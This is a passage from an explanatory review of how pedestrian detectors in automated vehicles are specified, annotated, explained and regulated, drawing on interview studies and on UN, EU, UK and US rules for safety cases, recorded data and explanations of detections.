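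Some participants no longer try to write complete requirements in advance. They start with a rough set and refine it through testing, much as Kurzidem and colleagues did with their factory robot. This approach is realistic, but it lets a team set a requirement it already knows the detector can meet, as with SMIRK's 93% detection rate.

*Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) uses the same interviews to study data, so its results don't independently confirm the first paper. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues found that companies had no common measure of how varied a dataset is, although a safety case depends on that variety. One team estimates its network's uncertainty and collects more images of whatever the network is unsure about. This method misses pedestrians that the network confidently mistakes for background.

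The researchers also asked workshop participants to vote on which problems mattered most. The participants cast only 46 votes. Data selection came first with six (13%), and data specification got three (7%). Reports of who attended differ. Heyn and colleagues count 25 participants, five of them interviewees, while Habibullah and colleagues report roughly 20, many of them interviewees. If the first count is right, the workshop was a much better check on the findings, because most participants had not been interviewed.

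### Is a construction worker a pedestrian?

Annotators need instructions on what to label and how. For *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues held 19 interviews about these instructions with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations, between September 2024 and February 2025. In 16 of the interviews, people described gaps in the instructions for rare or ambiguous cases. For example, it was unclear whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian.

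If annotators leave construction workers unlabelled, the network learns to treat them as background, and a test set labelled the same way won't reveal the problem. Suppose the test images show 1,000 people, including 20 unlabelled workers, and the detector finds 950 of the other 980 but none of the workers. The reported miss rate is 3.1%, although the detector missed 5% of the people. If it had found the workers, the test would have counted them as 20 false detections.

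Correct labels aren't enough either, since SMIRK's labels were correct and its filter still rejected the construction worker. So if a detector misses road workers, an engineer would need to check both the labels and the variety of people in the images.

Interviewees blamed many annotation problems on a lack of money and time. One said that the work pays too little to attract experts. Another reported that manual checks had fallen from 10% of the annotations to 5%, and some teams could annotate only a fifth of the data they had collected. Saeeda and colleagues connect this pressure to missing labels for partly hidden pedestrians, who are already hard to detect.

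Several interviewees wanted to know which version of the annotation instructions applied to each batch of images, and one had been unable to trace a problem to a version. A record of the versions could explain some missed pedestrians better than a heat map does. For example, it could show that annotators were told to skip construction workers until a certain date.

### Evidence for last month's detector

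Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, studied what happens when requirements change. They use "requirements debt" to mean incomplete, contradictory or outdated requirements that a team puts off correcting. They interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They report 13 companies, but their list of interviewees names only 11.

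A team may retrain its detector while the safety case still describes tests of the previous version. Saeeda and Abraham call this safety assurance lag. The old results may not hold for the new version.

One interviewee said the main requirement for a new version was to make sure that any regression "is justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". A new version of a pedestrian detector could, for example, miss fewer adults by day but more children at night. A team that tracks only the overall miss rate might not notice the regression, while a team that has set separate limits for children and for darkness would have to reject the version or openly change a limit.

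Saeeda and Abraham also describe transparency debt, which builds up when requirements for explanations become outdated or impossible to check. Their evidence for it is thin. One interviewee wanted predictions that end users could understand, but the paper doesn't establish what an explanation should contain or which decision it should improve. The paper also links requirements debt to more missed detections without measuring either.

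All four interview papers involve researchers from Chalmers or the University of Gothenburg, and they draw heavily on Swedish companies. Their agreement on annotation and rare cases is plausible, but weaker evidence than four independent studies would be. Interviews can establish that engineers struggle with vague annotation instructions. To find out whether clearer instructions make cars safer, a team could relabel the same images with them, retrain the same detector and count the pedestrians it misses on a carefully labelled test set.

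### What Siemens' engineers want from explanations

Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023), all of whom worked at Siemens, asked about explanations directly in *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*. They conducted 36 interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with people at Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. Only five of the interviews were about autonomous vehicles. The paper lists 19 data scientists and two safety engineers in its text, but 11 and three in its table. It lists two certification engineers in both.

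Most of the data scientists wanted to understand how their models reach decisions. Some already used Grad-CAM and other heat maps to trace errors and check whether a model relied on sensible features. Others doubted that these methods work on complex models and trusted only performance figures and black-box tests, which compare a model's outputs with the right answers. Even when explanations helped with evaluation, they often weren't enough to decide whether a model was ready for use.

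Safety engineers generally need to know causes, because a conventional safety argument traces a hazard to what produces it, but a neural network learns correlations. Interviewees thought that explanations could help to find errors and support audits, but could not establish a safety claim on their own. Decker and colleagues also found that safety engineers and others who would need explanation methods were mostly unfamiliar with them.

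People who monitor a model in use had more practical questions: what caused an error, how urgent it was, how certain the model had been and what to do next. A fleet operator would need much the same information after a robotaxi stopped for no obvious reason, and a heat map provides at most part of it.

The interviewees disagreed most about certification. Some wanted authorities to test models on hidden datasets without trying to understand how the models work. Others expected authorities to demand that developers understand their models in depth, and thought that explanations would then become part of certification. Decker and colleagues don't report how many people held each view or what jobs they had, so their paper doesn't show whether the split was between developers and certifiers.

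Testing a detector on hidden images would have an advantage over a track test with known dummies, because the manufacturer couldn't train on the images. But a manufacturer that could resubmit its detector many times would gradually learn what passes, and the result would cover only the kinds of people in the images. Supporters of explanations want evidence about the kinds of people the images leave out. To provide it, an explanation would have to predict misses that the authority could then check, and nobody has yet shown that explanations can do this for pedestrian detectors.

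Some of the demand for explanations had little to do with safety. Managers saw them as a selling point. Data scientists disliked being responsible for models they couldn't test properly. In several interviews, people hoped explanations would partly relieve data scientists of that burden, which could happen even if the explanations didn't prevent any missed detections.

### Europe and the United Nations

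The law may require a manufacturer to argue that its system is safe, supply test results, record data, or explain an individual decision. These four duties are easy to confuse. The laws below concern automated driving systems, whereas PAEB gets legal approval mainly through track tests.

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

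Under the global text, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system, write a safety case, report problems after sale, and test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. The co-chair of the group that drafted both texts explained that the texts rely more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the global text sets no single performance threshold. Much therefore depends on whether an assessor can find the weak points in a manufacturer's argument, such as a limit that changes between the requirement and the results.

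Regulation No. 185 binds manufacturers only in countries that apply it, and only once it has entered into force. Early 2027 is the more likely date, because regulations under the same UN agreement normally enter into force six months after the UN notifies member countries. Autonomous Vehicle International expected the process to take only about a month. The global text binds manufacturers only after a country writes it into its own law. Both texts may soon change, because the European Commission proposed amendments in October 2026, including a recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

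The rules also cover recorded data. A May 2026 proposal, described in another GlobalAutoRegs entry, would have cars store images from 7 s before to 7 s after an event. The forum revised the recording requirements again before the vote, so the adopted interval may differ. Seven seconds would have covered the whole sequence in Tempe, but images alone wouldn't have shown the system's changing labels. The published summaries list no requirement to explain individual detections.

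Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 already sets binding European Union rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers must document their safety assessment, pass an audit of their safety management and have their vehicles tested. The regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible safety target, though manufacturers may use another measure. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate on the road would take 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million km at 30 km/h.

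Cars approved under this regulation must also record events such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre or a detected collision. If a car never detects a pedestrian, it won't begin an emergency manoeuvre for them, so it may record nothing about the failure until the collision.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply to vehicles under EU approval law, but the Commission must take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules. They include automatic logging and outputs that users can interpret, so a future rule could require some form of explanation. Decker and colleagues read the Act's 2021 draft as a direct call for explanation tools, but the final Act doesn't directly require them in cars. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but this covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, not pedestrian detection.

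### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person watching the road. The government must also publish safety principles that aim to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves most details about evidence to later regulations. As of June 2025, the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

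Before the Act, the National Physical Laboratory recommended that automated decisions "must be explainable" and that cars store key data around an accident. The Act took up the second idea by letting the government make data collection and sharing a condition of authorisation, and by creating inspectors who investigate incidents and can demand information. It doesn't require an explanation of each detection.

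American federal law requires less before a car goes on sale, and it doesn't require a safety case for the automated driving system. The AV STEP proposal of January 2025 would have come closer by creating a voluntary national programme in which companies accepted independent assessment and reported on their operations in return for possible exemptions from vehicle standards.

NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. Mondaq reports that the agency had concluded few companies would join. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation had warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants, while the National Safety Council wanted the programme to be compulsory. Existing duties still apply. Companies must report certain crashes, and NHTSA can demand documents in an investigation, as it did from Tesla.

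The agency is also rewriting its standards for cars without manual controls. Its proposed braking standard would require these cars to stop within the same distance as other cars, measured from when the software sends the electronic braking command. A car that never detected pedestrians could therefore pass, so the standard can't replace a detection test such as those in FMVSS No. 127. The existing braking test is no stricter in this respect, since it starts when someone presses the pedal. Other drafts would remove requirements for windscreen wipers and gear selectors, according to Axios' *Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era* (2026).

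A paper that NHTSA submitted to the UN drafting group in October 2026 lists safety cases and data recording among its possible chapters, as GlobalAutoRegs shows. This suggests that the agency is still interested in both, but the paper imposes no requirements.

| Rules | Safety case | Test results | Recorded data | Explanation of one detection | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Required | Required | Required | None listed | Once in force, where a country applies it |
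| EU approval rules | Required, as a documented safety assessment | Required | Required | No | Yes |
| Britain's 2024 Act | Details left to regulations | Details left to regulations | Government may require it | No | Partly; full system planned for 2027 |
| US federal rules | No | Manufacturers certify to vehicle standards | Crash reports, but no duty to store detections | No | Yes |

### Should a car have to explain what it saw?

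In *Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze argue that automated vehicles should explain what they have "seen", what they plan to do and what they have done whenever passengers, regulators, insurers or accident investigators ask. Their undated guidance comes from SAX (Sense-Assess-eXplain), an Oxford project, and the University of York publishes it. Because many companies contribute to one car, they expect explanations to help establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. They find the existing rules too general and want specific ones for automated vehicles.

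The Tempe crash supports part of their case, because the logs didn't show why Uber's system kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg. But explanations on demand work least well when the car misses somebody. Omeiza and Kunze report that, in one of their studies, people made more positive comments about trust only after "why not" explanations, which give the reason the car didn't do something else. Suppose a passenger asks why the car didn't brake for a man at the kerb whom it had failed to detect. If the software builds its answer from its own detections, it will give the passenger a clear but wrong answer, that nobody was there.

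Their guidance also acknowledges that researchers on autonomous driving have mostly judged explanations through user studies rather than tests of faithfulness. A law that only required an explanation would let a manufacturer supply one that people like, even if it isn't faithful. A stricter law would have to name a method and a test, and which heat maps score best depends on the test.

Tests measure misses directly, and logs can show which stage failed, as they did for Uber. But tests cover only the situations in them, and a log that contains no box gives very little information about why the box is missing. These limits weaken the opposing view that performance evidence and logs are enough.

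A better duty would be to keep what an investigator needs to reproduce the detection: the original sensor data, the detector's outputs and the exact software version. The investigator could then rerun the detector on the same images, or edit them, for example by brightening a dark coat, to see whether it detects the person. If a car stored 14 s of images at ten a second, D-RISE would need less than three hours to explain one detection in each of the 140 images, at the speed Petsiuk and colleagues measured for YOLOv3. That is easily fast enough for an investigation, and the investigator could test the explanation instead of having to trust the manufacturer.

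Such a duty would still miss many failures if only a collision triggered the recording. If a pedestrian jumped out of the way of a car that never detected them, the car would not save the images. Regulators could also ask fleets to store random samples of ordinary driving and have people check them for missed pedestrians, but this would be expensive and would mean keeping pictures of people who were not involved in a crash.
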